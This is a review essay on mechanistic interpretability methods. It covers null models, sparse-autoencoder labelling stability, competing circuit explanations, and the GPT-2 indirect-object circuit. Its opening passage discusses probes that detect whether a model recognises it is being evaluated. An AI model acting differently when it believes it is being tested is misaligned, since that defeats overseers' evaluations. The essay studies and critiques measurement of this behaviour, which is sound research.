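This doesn't prove that Nguyen and colleagues' probe detects layout, because that probe learned from different answers to the same questions. But they had noticed that prompts it classified as tests often had more structure, and that it mistook some users' maths questions for tests. Devbunova's conclusion that the retrained probe learned "the underlying concept" also goes too far, because all the deployment prompts came from one collection of chats and the probe may have learned to recognise that collection.

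Other researchers built on the original result. *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (2025) describes probes trained on the same contrasting prompts and scored on the same benchmark. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, found an AUROC above 0.7 at the best layer of six open models. Steering towards the "evaluation" side made the model's text show awareness of a test more clearly, by 0.2 to 1.5 points on a scale from 0 to 3. But their probe's score barely predicted which responses would mention a test, with correlations below 0.19. Because they compared benchmark prompts with real chats, layout could still explain part of the AUROC.

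A good scope declaration therefore reports the nearest case that the researchers tried and what happened there. For the sentiment direction that Tigges and colleagues trained to change the output, the declaration could say that patching flipped every prediction on template reviews and 53.5% on real ones. That would be more informative than "film reviews only", which is also accurate. Lan and colleagues suggest making such reporting compulsory, so that researchers could call a circuit claim confirmed only after it had passed tests on prompts from outside the original distribution.

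The declaration should also specify the prompts' source and language, and any filtering, such as keeping only prompts the model answers correctly. It should give the exact metric for the task and, for ablations, specify whether the researchers replaced activations with zeros, averages or values from other inputs.

An author who expects a result to hold in other models should say whether they expect the same function, time of appearance in training, position, links to other components or geometry. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, defines a model by its architecture, starting parameters and training data, and asks which parts of a finding should carry over when one of these changes. Trott examined attention heads that look at the previous token in nine training runs for each of four sizes of Pythia. Strong attention to the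 previous token emerged at around 1,000 training steps in all four sizes, but the heads' positions in the model varied more.

Mechanistic Validity's *Interpretive Validity* adds the level of description to what authors should state. Ablation alone supports only the claim that a head is necessary for a task. To say that the head carries out a step of an algorithm, researchers also need evidence from its weights and from swapping activations according to a stated causal model. Mechanistic Validity allows the claim "this head solves the problem" only with behavioural evidence from other architectures. That last rule seems wrong because it confuses how deep a claim goes with how many models it covers. What a head does in GPT-2 doesn't depend on what happens in another network.

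### Settings that move the score

Authors should declare their choices in automated feature labelling separately, because there are so many of them. A language model reads texts that activate a sparse-autoencoder feature and writes an explanation of the feature. Another model then uses the explanation to predict where the feature will be active, and more accurate predictions give the explanation a higher score. Researchers compare these scores to argue that one autoencoder design produces more interpretable features than another.

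van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, varied the settings for features from two models and checked whether each feature kept its score. They measured this with the intraclass correlation,

ICC = variance between features / (variance between features + variance within features).

A value of 1 means the setting makes no difference, and they treat values below 0.5 as poor. The table shows results for two of the four scoring methods they tested. In simulation, the scoring model predicts how active the feature is at each token. In detection, it picks out the texts that activate the feature.

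| What changed | Simulation (Pythia-160M / Apertus-8B) | Detection (Pythia-160M / Apertus-8B) |
|---|---|---|
| Random draw of example texts | −0.02 / −0.05 | 0.18 / 0.07 |
| Text corpus | 0.03 / 0.16 | 0.15 / 0.41 |
| Model that writes the explanation | 0.57 / 0.44 | 0.75 / 0.85 |
| Wording of the explanation | 0.86 / 0.93 | 0.82 / 0.93 |

The random draw should not affect a feature's score, but scores were barely consistent from one draw to the next. The ten highest-scoring features in one draw overlapped with the top ten in another about as much as expected by chance, or less. For simulation scores on Pythia, the draw alone accounted for 59% of the variance and the autoencoder's design for less than 7%. Van der Ben and colleagues found that detection scores were instead most sensitive to the corpus. Some of the variation between corpora may be legitimate, since a feature for computer code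 should score differently on Wikipedia. But scores also differed between two collections of general web text.

van der Ben and colleagues want papers to report the corpus, the number of example texts and how the researchers selected them, the number of random draws, the explaining model and its version, and at least one measure of stability. They should have added the model that does the scoring. They used the same one throughout, and they acknowledge that earlier work found that this choice matters too. The stability measure is the most valuable item, because another team could copy every other setting and still get a different top ten.

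### Dropping the causal words

Lin and Liu's protocol applies only to papers that use causal vocabulary, so authors can avoid it by describing their results in other terms, which Lin and Liu accept. Rewording would be an improvement if the new terms matched the evidence, but "circuit" and "represents" suggest causation without mentioning it. The first requirement, that authors declare which kind of claim they are making, should help. Somebody still has to check the declaration, though, and the kinds of claim are hard to tell apart. Lin and Liu acknowledge that a looser rule about the word "causal" could have put three of their ten audited papers in a different category.

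The work on evaluation awareness shows a bigger gap in the protocol. Nguyen and colleagues could have truthfully declared that their probe shows an association, and the protocol would then not have required them to address layout, the most important alternative explanation. The checklist covers alternatives, robustness and limits for claims at every rung. A conference could use the checklist for every paper and add the protocol for causal claims.

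Boilerplate is harder to prevent. Lin and Liu provide templates for authors to copy into their methods sections, so every patching paper might soon list the same three assumptions in the same words. They respond that reviewers should tell substantive statements from perfunctory ones, but busy reviewers need a quick way to do it. One possible test is whether the statement could appear unchanged in another paper. "Patching might activate other pathways" could, but "the effect halved when we also ablated the four backup heads" (an invented example) reports the result of a particular experiment.

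Lan and colleagues would penalize work that doesn't follow minimal practices by marking it "largely uncertain". This would give authors a reason to do more than paste in a paragraph, as long as pasting one in didn't count as following the practice.

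## How should a paper deal with rival explanations?

An author can fill in the "alternatives" field of a checklist with one sentence and no experiment, but to rule out a rival explanation, she has to work out what each explanation predicts and run a test for which those predictions differ. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, asked for this long before the current proposals. They complained that hypotheses in the field lacked "concrete null and alternative outcomes", so nobody had said which results would count for or against a hypothesis.

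They illustrate the remedy with neurons that respond to one feature, such as curves. The claim that such neurons are "the foundation" of a network is too vague to test. The prediction that researchers will find such neurons could prove false, but it could also come true by chance, since a few may turn up anyway. A better hypothesis is that ablating the neurons lowers accuracy. The strongest version adds the rival explanation that the network may rely on directions spread across many neurons. If single neurons matter, ablating the curve neurons should lower accuracy on round objects in proportion to how selective those neurons are. If the rival is right, removing a spread-out direction should lower accuracy more than removing single neurons.

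Leavitt and Morcos also describe what happens without such tests. One team found a neuron that responded to sentiment in a network trained to predict text. When another team ablated it, the network detected sentiment almost as well as before. Other researchers studied saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that supposedly drove a network's decision. Many methods produced nearly the same maps after the researchers replaced all the network's weights with random ones.

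### The dead salmon

In 2009 neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found spots in its brain that apparently predicted the emotions in the pictures. The researchers had tested many spots without correcting for the number of tests. At the usual 5% threshold, 1,000 tests on noise produce about 50 false positives.

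*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) applies the lesson to neural networks. Its authors gave BERT, an older language model, random weights and ran 300 sentences from film reviews through it. Several components of the untrained network's activations correlated with sentiment, and a probe predicted sentiment better than chance. The authors deliberately left out the correction for multiple tests, which they expect would remove the correlations. The correction wouldn't remove the probe's result, because a random network still passes on some information about which words went in, and words such as "horrible" are good evidence of sentiment.

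The paper separates four ways in which an explanation can fail and recommends something to report for each.

| Failure | What goes wrong | What authors should report |
|---|---|---|
| Estimation error | The result changes with the random seed, data or settings, or researchers ran many tests without correction | Confidence sets, or how much the result varies |
| Misspecification | Even the best explanation of the permitted kind fits poorly | The error that remains |
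| Non-identifiability | Several incompatible explanations fit equally well | The whole set of explanations, not one member |
| Mismatch between quantity and claim | Researchers measure one thing and claim another, such as probe accuracy for "computes" | Comparisons with null models, and whether the claim is descriptive, predictive, causal or mechanistic |

Authors should also state what they are explaining, for which inputs, and what kinds of explanation they considered. They should list the alternatives they couldn't rule out.

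More data reduces estimation error but doesn't rule out rival explanations. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026), for example, treats the evaluation of a circuit as the estimation of an average score over inputs and interventions, and certifies statistically that the score is high. This helps determine whether one method really outperforms another, but another circuit might have an equally high certified score.

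### A test with numbers

A null model is a comparison system known to lack the claimed mechanism. To test a result against one, researchers build B null models, run exactly the same method on each, and calculate

p = (1 + number of null scores at least as high as the observed score) / (B + 1).

Suppose a probe reads sentiment from a trained network with 82% accuracy. A researcher makes 20 copies of the network with random weights and trains a new probe on each. The new probes' accuracy ranges from 70% to 79%, averaging 75%. None reaches 82%, so p = 1/21, or about 0.048. If one had scored 83%, p would be 2/21, or about 0.095. The original probe beats guessing by 32 points but beats the random-network average by only 7, and training can explain only those 7 points.

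With B copies, p can't fall below 1/(B + 1). The salmon paper notes that 20 copies are therefore enough to get below 0.05, which is true for a single test. A researcher who tests all 12 layers of the standard BERT model and divides the threshold by 12 would need at least 239 copies.

They tried the test on three probing tasks, with 100 randomised null models for each. For sentiment in film reviews, every layer of the trained BERT model beat guessing by a wide margin, but none was statistically distinguishable from the random networks. For parts of speech, only the middle layers were distinguishable. The third task was to predict the latitude and longitude of places from a small Pythia model's representations of their names. Here the null models kept the trained embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent each token before the first layer, and randomised the layers after them. The embeddings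 alone explained about 45% of the variance in location. This fell to about 38% by the last random layer, and the trained model's final layers did clearly better. So the trained layers add some information about location, but much of it is already in the embeddings.

The sentiment result shows that probe accuracy "well above chance" is weak evidence that a network computes something. BERT may still have learned something about sentiment beyond individual words. The probes used 1,000 sentences and activations averaged over each sentence, and the gap between BERT and the random networks grew in the later layers, so a larger test might well find a difference.

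### Why a random network is a weak rival

If a trained network beats a random one, that shows only that training made some difference, as we would expect. The comparison is an even weaker test for interventions, because a random network can't do the task and so has no ability for an ablation to destroy. Tigges and colleagues used a better control when they ablated random directions in the trained network.

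A stronger null model keeps as much of the original as possible and removes only what the claim is about. The salmon paper suggests several, and each rules out a different explanation.

| Comparison | Explanation that a clear win counts against |
|---|---|
| All weights random | The architecture and the input text are enough to produce the score |
| Embeddings kept, later layers random | The information was already in the embeddings |
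| One block of layers random | The result doesn't depend on what that block learned |
| Activations rotated at random | Any set of axes would look as meaningful as the network's neurons |
| Partly trained network | The structure appears before the ability it is supposed to explain |
| Labels shuffled | The probe is flexible enough to fit anything |

The comparison has to suit the claim. Rotating the activations is a good test of a claim about single neurons, but it is useless for a linear probe, which can learn the rotated direction. Most of these tests also take little compute. None requires retraining the model, and several need at most one pass through it.

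Sometimes the most important rival explanation isn't on any general list. Comparing results with those from a random network might have shown that a probe for evaluation awareness got much of its score from the text of the prompts. But to find out that the probe was tracking the prompts' layout, Devbunova had to think of that possibility and rewrite the prompts to test it.

### Readable features in random networks

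In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) compared sparse autoencoders trained on real models with ones trained on null models. They used Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, taking each model in its trained form, as it was before training, and with its weights replaced by random numbers of similar size. As a further control, they fed a trained model fresh noise in place of each token's embedding.

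The researchers scored automatic explanations of 100 features from each autoencoder. The score measured how well a language model could use an explanation to judge which highlighted tokens really activated the feature. In many settings, trained and random networks had similar scores, while the noise control stayed near chance. In one untrained network, a feature's strongest examples all contained the word "trainers", but the language model described the feature as covering people who train others, units of measurement and certain abbreviations. A reader who saw only that description might think it was a concept the network had learned.

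Bricken and colleagues, however, found that such scores separated a trained one-layer network from a random one, and Heap and colleagues also saw a wider gap in their smallest models. Another team found that autoencoders extracted far more meaningful structure from trained chess networks than from random ones. Heap and colleagues reply that text is a special case, because most words are rare and a feature that detects one rare word is easy to explain. Useful concepts in chess need not be rare.

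They also measured how widely each feature's activity was spread over different tokens, and this did separate the trained networks from the random ones. In trained models the spread increased in later layers, whereas features in random networks mostly stayed tied to one or a few tokens. So their title is too broad, since it drops the abstract's "in many settings" and suggests that no automated measure works. Their experiments rule out using a high average explanation score as proof that features reflect learned computation, but they don't claim that autoencoders find nothing more in trained models.

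### Too many circuits

A null model can show that a method finds explanations where there are none, but not whether a real network has one explanation or thousands. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) investigated this in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, using networks small enough to search completely. Their main example had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true.

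They tested every possible circuit by deleting everything outside it, and 85 circuits reproduced the network's answers perfectly. They then looked for ways to read the neurons in each circuit as logic gates, and found an average of 535.8 consistent readings per circuit, or about 45,500 in total. They also started from two candidate algorithms and searched for places in the network that behaved like the algorithms' internal steps. In tests using interchange interventions, 159 such matches scored perfectly, including some for each algorithm.

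As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 when the search started from circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 when it started from algorithms. No network had exactly one circuit interpretation.

These totals exaggerate the disagreement somewhat. They can count circuits separately even if the circuits differ by only one redundant connection or run the same algorithm in different places. The networks were also trained on unusually simple tasks. When Méloux and colleagues trained one network on several logic gates at once, the number of explanations fell, at least up to four gates. A language model uses its neurons for far more tasks, so it may have fewer duplicate explanations. But a larger network trained to distinguish handwritten zeros from ones had 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone.

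Méloux and colleagues discuss whether it matters that rival explanations can fit the same network. Physicists use two formulations of classical mechanics that assume different underlying quantities but make identical predictions. Someone who only wants to predict or control a network could likewise accept any explanation that lets them do so. That position is reasonable, but an author who writes "the network computes XOR by this algorithm" can't rely on it, because the claim is about which algorithm the network uses.

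### Choosing between two pathways

An appendix to *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* uses a small example to show how better experiments can rule out some rival explanations. The input X is 0 or 1. Two components, A and B, each copy X, and the output is 1 if either component is 1. To test a circuit, researchers set everything outside it to 0.

| Proposed circuit | Right on ordinary inputs? | Predicted output when X = 0 and researchers set A to 1 | Predicted output when X = 0 and researchers set B to 1 |
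|---|---|---|---|
| A only | Yes | 1 | 0 |
| B only | Yes | 0 | 1 |
| A and B | Yes | 1 | 1 |
| The real network | – | 1 | 1 |

All three circuits ("A only", "B only" and the larger one) have perfect faithfulness. Choosing the simplest doesn't identify the right one, because "A only" and "B only" are equally simple and both are wrong. Setting A and B individually rules out both, leaving only the larger circuit.

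The paper states this generally. Let q be a question about the network, such as what it will output if researchers set A to 1, and let e be a candidate explanation. Its error is

L(e) = average over q of D(the network's answer to q, e's answer to q),

where D measures how far apart the answers are. The explanation is identifiable if exactly one candidate has the lowest error. If at least one candidate answers every question correctly, asking more questions can only shrink the set of perfect candidates. Authors can still favour their preferred explanation by considering only a few candidates, and the paper's remedy is merely that they disclose this.

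In the example, we know which interventions will separate the candidates. In a language model, a backup pathway may become active only in certain contexts, and most of the effort goes into finding the right interventions. Interchange interventions are the right kind, but Méloux and colleagues found many perfect matches even when using them.

### Any algorithm in any network

Interchange interventions are even less decisive if researchers use a very flexible method to locate an algorithm's variables. They convert an activation h into new coordinates φ(h), replace some of these coordinates with values from another input, and convert the result back. The score is the share of swaps after which the network gives the answer the algorithm predicts.

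In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved that if the conversion φ can be any reversible function, a perfect match exists between any algorithm and any network that solves the same task. The proof also assumes, among other things, that no layer loses information about the input and that every output remains reachable from every layer. When φ can be any reversible function, it can be complicated enough to perform the algorithm's computation itself.

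They tested this in Pythia models on completing a sentence with the right name. The proposed algorithm had one internal variable, which recorded the order in which the names appeared. With a neural network as φ, the match was perfect in models with random weights, which can't do the task. With a linear φ, which most researchers use, the match was nearly perfect only in the fully trained model.

Researchers could therefore answer the criticism by allowing only linear conversions. This works if models store the relevant information linearly, but there is growing evidence that some isn't stored that way. Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to decide how much flexibility to allow. They also concede that their theorem guarantees only that a perfect φ exists, not that anyone could learn it from limited data or that it would work on new inputs. Their experiments partly fill this gap by testing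 on held-out examples, though these were of the same kind as the training examples.

The salmon paper overstates this result when its appendix credits Sutter and colleagues with a proof that existing methods can explain random networks. Their theorem assumes that the network solves the task, so the evidence about random networks comes from their experiments, where the striking failures needed a non-linear φ. Authors who use a flexible φ can address the problem by reporting the score that the same φ design achieves on a random copy of the network.

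### Testing a circuit against an ideal

In *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues compared a circuit with an ideal circuit and with a collection of random ones. They derived three tests from the ideal and applied them to six circuits from earlier research. Two were synthetic circuits that their designers had hard-coded into a model, and both passed all three tests. The table shows the other four, which researchers had discovered in trained models.

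| What an ideal circuit would do | Induction | Python documentation | GPT-2 names | Comparing years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equivalence: outscore the full model on about half of the prompts | Fail | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Independence: leave a remainder whose score is unrelated to the full model's | Pass | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Minimality: contain no unnecessary connections | Pass | Pass | Fail | Fail |

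To test minimality, they needed a baseline for the effect of removing an unnecessary connection. They added random paths to the circuit, assumed that these were useless, and measured the effect of removing a connection from one of them. A connection in the original circuit is suspect if removing it has no more effect than that. In two of the discovered circuits, they could remove 20% of the connections with little loss, so each contained a smaller circuit that was a rival explanation.

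Unusually, these tests treat the circuit as ideal unless there is enough evidence against it, so a circuit can pass because the researchers used too few prompts. With very many prompts, even a small departure from the ideal can make a circuit fail, although the equivalence test allows a margin that the researchers choose.

In a more flexible test, researchers draw random circuits and check whether the proposed one matches the full model better than, say, 90% of them. Shi and colleagues report that the discovered circuits are far from random, even though most failed the strict tests. How impressive that is depends on the random circuits, because those with only a few connections are easy to beat, while those that share most of the proposed circuit's components are much harder. Researchers who report "better than random" should therefore specify how they drew the random circuits.

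### Predictions made in advance

Nothing so far stops researchers from settling on an explanation after they have looked at the network. Bugaud's *A Statistical Framework for Mechanistic Claims in Neural Networks* proposes a procedure that does, called Predict–Intervene–Validate. The researcher derives a prediction from the mechanism, records it with the criteria for success, and only then generates the test data. The researcher then intervenes at several strengths, with controls, and finally checks whether the claim holds under new conditions without adjusting any settings.

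Bugaud applied it to a claim about Elman networks, small networks that read their input one step at a time. The claim concerned internal dimensions that don't vary with the input. The recorded prediction reached an AUROC of 0.97 on 300 new networks. At the threshold fixed in advance, 97.8% of its positive predictions were correct and it found 92.0% of the true cases. Altering the proposed mechanism broke the behaviour in all 393 attempts, and the claim held in all 160 tests at 12.5 times the original scale.

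Thirteen of 15 candidate hypotheses failed the criteria Bugaud had set in advance. This may be the most useful number because it shows that the procedure rejects hypotheses, which is hard to tell from a paper that presents one successful explanation. But the procedure suits claims about a population of networks. Someone studying a single commercial model can't train 300 more, although she could still make predictions about new prompts or later versions. Advance predictions also don't separate rivals that predict the same thing. In the example with two pathways, "A only" and "B only" would both pass a blind test on ordinary inputs.

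### When several explanations survive

If the evidence fits several explanations, the salmon paper asks authors to report all of them. Authors can often still make a definite claim about something on which those explanations agree. Suppose researchers know only that "A only", "B only" and "A and B" all reproduce the network's ordinary outputs. They can say that either pathway is enough to produce the behaviour. They can't say that disabling A would stop it, because the behaviour would continue under "B only" and "A and B". This doesn't matter to someone who only wants to predict the output, but a safety team that plans to disable A needs to know which explanation is right.

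Researchers can report all the surviving explanations only if they know what they are. Méloux and colleagues could list every circuit because their networks had only a handful of neurons. Nobody can do this for a language model, so a paper that rejects three rivals has shown only that its explanation is better than those three. Authors are also poorly placed to think of the rival that would refute their claim. In research on networks trained on group operations, other teams found that the published accounts were incomplete.

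A paper should describe how its authors searched for rival explanations, including whether they asked anyone who doubted the result. It should call the explanation it favors the best of those tested. The salmon paper exempts exploratory work, whose purpose is to produce hypotheses. That seems right, as long as authors who use the exemption call their circuit a hypothesis in the abstract as well as the body.

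## Do the schemes agree on the same finding, and can a grade be checked?

The GPT-2 circuit that completes a sentence with the right name is useful for comparing the schemes because several of them have already been used to assess it and other researchers have retested it. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) studied how the smallest GPT-2 model completes sentences such as "After Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right answer is "Mary", the indirect object, so researchers call the task indirect object identification (IOI).

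### Three steps and 26 heads

Wang and colleagues filled 15 sentence templates with random names, places and objects. They measured the model's preference for the right name over the wrong one by the difference between their logits. A logit is the score a model gives a possible next token before converting scores to probabilities, and the difference between two logits is the logarithm of the ratio of those probabilities. The difference averaged 3.56, which corresponds to the right name being about 35 times as likely as the wrong one. The right name scored higher than the wrong one in 99.3% of sentences. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) gives only 79.7% accuracy for the same model, perhaps because the 99.3% figure requires the right name to score higher than the wrong name but not every other word.

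To find the circuit, they worked backwards from the output with a technique they called path patching. They replaced one attention head's output with its output on a sentence containing three unrelated names, but only along the direct route to a chosen later component, and measured how far the logit difference fell. In their account the model works in three steps:

1. Duplicate-token heads act at the second "John", look back to the first, and signal that the name is a repeat and where it first appeared.
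2. S-inhibition heads (S for subject) carry this signal to the end of the sentence, where it steers later heads away from "John".
3. Name-mover heads attend to the remaining name and copy it to the output.

Four more classes of heads bring the total to 26 of the model's 144, although the conference abstract of *Interpretability in the Wild* gives 28. Two of these classes provide a second way to detect the repeated name. Another makes the right answer less likely, and the last contains backups for the name movers.

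The evidence for individual roles is fairly strong. When Wang and colleagues simulated a name mover attending fully to a name, that name came out among the top five predictions over 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. They also patched the S-inhibition heads with outputs from altered sentences, and found that the logit difference was roughly

2.31p + 0.99t.

Here p is 1 if the signal about the repeated name's position is intact and −1 if it is reversed. The value of t is 1, 0 or −1 if the signal about the name itself is intact, random or reversed. With both signals reversed, the logit difference was −3.16, so the model preferred "John" almost as strongly as it had preferred "Mary".

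They then tested the whole circuit by replacing the output of every head outside it with that head's average over sentences with three unrelated names. The logit difference fell by 0.46, to 87% of the full model's. This 87% is the circuit's faithfulness score. They left the model's MLP layers, which process each token separately, running throughout. When they ablated all of these except the first in the full model, the logit difference dropped to −1.1, so the 26 heads can't do the task by themselves.

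Their second test, completeness, asks whether the circuit and the full model still behave alike after losing the same heads. If F is the average logit difference, M the model, C the circuit and K any set of heads in the circuit, then

|F(C without K) − F(M without K)|

should be small. It was small for random sets and for whole classes of heads. But a search for bad cases found sets for which the gap reached 3.09, and Wang and colleagues reported that their circuit fails the hardest version of the test. The backups are one reason to expect trouble. Removing all three name movers from the full model lowered the logit difference by only 5%, because other heads took over. A simpler circuit of 13 heads, without the backups, was also about as faithful as the full 26.

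### What later work changed

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, used the same task to show how patching along a single direction can mislead. Wang and colleagues had found that an MLP layer between the S-inhibition heads and the name movers was unimportant. Yet patching along a direction that an optimiser found in that layer removed 46.7% of the logit difference. Patching the whole layer removed none of it and slightly strengthened the right answer.

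Their toy network explains how this can happen. It turns an input x into three activations, (x, 0, x), and calculates

output = 0·h₁ + 2·h₂ + 1·h₃ = x.

Suppose a network has three activations. The first has no effect on the output, the second is always zero in normal runs, and the third determines the output in those runs. With input 1, the activations are (1, 0, 1). A researcher then patches in the value from a run with input 5 along the diagonal between the first two activations. Because the first activation differs between the runs, the patch changes both, giving activations of (3, 2, 1) and an output of 5. The patch has switched on the second unit, which the network never normally uses, but the researcher seems to have found where the network stores its input. In GPT-2, the effect of patching fell from 46.7% to 13.5% after Makelov and colleagues removed the part of the direction that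 cannot influence the output.

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) object that good explanations can count as illusions under this definition, and attribute the observed cases to how Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated their directions. Makelov and colleagues admit that the true explanation is hard to define and that the layer might contain two meaningful signals that normally cancel. They think this is unlikely, partly because they could find such directions even after giving the layer random weights.

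None of this refutes the name circuit, which consists of whole attention heads. Makelov and colleagues used the circuit to find a direction they consider genuine, located in the residual stream activations that the name movers read. Patching along it flipped 74.8% of answers.

The 87% has held up less well. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, rescored the circuit with small changes to the method and got results from below 0% to above 100%. Replacing activations with ones from another sentence, instead of with an average, lowered the score. Ablating connections between heads, instead of whole heads, raised the median well above 100%, which means the cut-down model preferred the right name more strongly than GPT-2 does. This result especially worries Miller and colleagues because ablating connections best matches the circuit as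 Wang and colleagues described it.

The score even depends on whether you average before or after dividing. Suppose the full model's logit differences on two prompts are 4 and 1, and the circuit's are 3 and 2. Both average 2.5, so dividing the circuit's average by the model's gives a score of 100%. If you calculate a percentage for each prompt first, you get 75% and 200%, which average 137.5%. Wang and colleagues averaged first, which gave the lower score on their data too. Their scores also varied widely from prompt to prompt, so a good average can hide many prompts on which the circuit behaves quite unlike the model.

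Miller and colleagues conclude that the type of ablation helps define what a faithfulness score measures. Setting activations to zero removes the information that a name should come next, while replacing them with their average over similar sentences keeps it. The 87% is therefore correct, but it measures something narrower than how much of the task the circuit does. A circuit's size similarly depends on the faithfulness threshold chosen. In the standard model tested in *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way* (2026), a circuit for this task needed 1,000 connections to reach 85% faithfulness but 16,000 to reach 95%.

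Mechanistic Validity credits Méloux and colleagues with finding alternative circuits for this task, but they studied much smaller networks. Their results make rival circuits in GPT-2 plausible but don't demonstrate one. The equally faithful 13-head circuit is better evidence, as are Mahale's defensible analyses of the same task, which usually differed on which layers mattered most. Lan and colleagues also point to an online comment by a researcher who retested the circuit with causal scrubbing, a method that swaps activations between inputs that the proposed explanation treats as equivalent. The circuit recovered only a fraction of the original logit difference, and the researcher was unsure how to interpret the figure.

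### Five verdicts

The verdict on this circuit varies widely between schemes. The first row below applies the codebook from Joshi and colleagues to the paper's wording, and the last row refers back to the strict tests that Shi and colleagues ran.

| Scheme | Question it answers | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Joshi and colleagues | Is the wording stronger than the method? | One rung too strong, or no gap, depending on the coder |
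| Mechanistic Validity | How good is the evidence for the mechanism? | "Causally suggestive, approaching Mechanistically supported" |
| Lin and Liu | Did the authors state and test their assumptions? | Implied causal claim; assumptions partly discussed; no test that could refute the claim; a score in place of assumptions |
| Lan and colleagues | Does a written explanation report the expected evidence? | 8 of 10 checks passed, for a toy version |
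| Shi and colleagues | Does the circuit behave like an ideal one? | Failed all three strict tests |

Patching and ablation belong on the middle of Pearl's three rungs. Wang and colleagues write that their circuit "implements" the task, and a coder who reads this as "computes" would put the claim on the top rung. A coder who relied on the title, which refers only to "a circuit", might find no gap between the claim and the evidence. Neither coder would need to know that the circuit failed its completeness test, because the score depends on the type of experiment, not its result.

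The high mark from Lan and colleagues' tool is the least informative, because the tool doesn't check whether the evidence is true and the toy explanation it graded isn't Wang and colleagues' paper. The tool looks for evidence on ten points, including sufficiency, necessity and comparison with null models. The toy explanation failed only on repeating the analysis from several random starts and on exploring ties, which arise when two components look equally dispensable during pruning. The real paper would have more trouble passing on necessity, since removing the name movers barely affected the model.

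The circuit's fame is a further problem for automated graders, because a grader that knows the literature may fill gaps in an explanation from memory, sometimes incorrectly. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) includes an answin which GPT-5 describes the circuit by citing published reports and wrongly attributes the original work to Anthropic. Wang and colleagues were at Redwood Research and the University of California, Berkeley.

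Two of the schemes contradict each other on falsifiability. Mechanistic Validity gives the circuit an implicit pass, because a supposed name mover that didn't copy names would count against the claim. Lin and Liu record no test that could refute it. The two criteria differ slightly, since a claim can be refutable even if nobody has tried to refute it, but Wang and colleagues did try. Their completeness test searched for sets of heads whose knockout would affect the circuit and the model differently, and found some. Lin and Liu list completeness among the scores that authors offer in place of assumptions. Here, though, it tested the first assumption on their list for patching studies, that the circuit includes every causal pathway, and the assumption failed.

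Lin and Liu's complaint that Wang and colleagues never engaged with parallel pathways is also unfair. That problem concerns directions within a layer, and Makelov and colleagues raised it a year after Wang and colleagues' paper.

Much of the disagreement comes from treating "the IOI circuit" as one claim. The claim that three particular heads copy names has good support from several kinds of experiment. The claim that 26 heads can do most of the task when the other heads' outputs are replaced with their averages is true under one scoring method and doubtful under others. Wang and colleagues themselves found evidence against the claim that these heads are everything the model uses. Grading the three claims separately would be more informative than any of the five verdicts in the table.

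### Checking the case study

A grade is only as good as the grader's reading of the paper. Mechanistic Validity's case study misreports several of the experiments it grades.

| Case study | Wang and colleagues |
|---|---|
| Ablating the circuit removes 87% of the logit difference | The circuit keeps 87% when the other heads are ablated |
| Removing head 9.9, a name mover, costs about 1.2 points | Removing it from the circuit costs 0.36, from 2.62 to 2.26 |
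| The study includes a baseline of random components | The baseline is the hand-picked circuit of 13 heads |
| The link from duplicate-token to S-inhibition heads is inferred from the order of layers | Path patching tested the link directly |
| No experiment steers the circuit towards a particular name | Patching the S-inhibition heads reversed the model's preference |
| Nobody has examined GPT-2 Medium | A preliminary look found that some heads with a direct effect don't attend to the two names |

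The first error matters most because it treats one number as evidence of both sufficiency and necessity. A circuit with a perfect backup keeps 100% of the behaviour when it runs alone, but removing it leaves the behaviour unchanged. The second 87% in the paper is the 3.09 gap from the completeness test as a share of 3.56, and it counts against the circuit.

The starting value of 2.62 in the paper's figures for head 9.9 is also odd. It appears to be the intact circuit's score, but it is only 74% of the full model's 3.56. Mechanistic Validity rightly criticizes the lack of a confidence interval for the 87%.

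The first three errors make the evidence look stronger than it is and the last three make it look weaker, so they don't suggest a bias, but they do affect the grade. To leave the bottom tier, Proposed, a claim needs an ablation that does more damage than ablating a random set of components of the same size. Without the random baseline and the supposed 87% loss, the case study has no evidence that the circuit as a whole meets this condition. Under the site's rules, the circuit would then stay at Proposed, which seems too harsh for a claim backed by so many successful patching experiments.

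The site also misapplies its weakest-link rule. It rates the five types of validity as Partial, Causally suggestive, Weak, Partial and Strong. Only one of these ratings is a tier, so nobody can take the minimum without first deciding which tier "Weak" corresponds to. Whichever tier that is, a claim rated Weak on one type of validity should not be described as "approaching" the third tier. The site rates interpretive validity as Strong, even though the case study calls one of its criteria, the exclusion of alternative explanations, weak.

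### Testing grades against known circuits

Correcting these mistakes would make the grade more consistent, but it wouldn't show that the grade measures how well supported a claim is. If it does, claims with higher grades should be right more often. Nobody knows GPT-2's true circuits, so testing this directly requires networks whose circuits are known in advance.

Tracr compiles a short program into the weights of a small transformer, the type of network used in language models. The weights come from the program rather than from training, so the designers know which algorithm the network runs. InterpBench contains 86 semi-synthetic transformers that researchers trained to carry out chosen circuits, so their weights look more like those of an ordinary network. MIB, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, compares methods on standard tasks, with public leaderboards and private test sets.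 One part tests methods for finding circuits, and the other tests methods for finding where a network stores the variables of a causal model.

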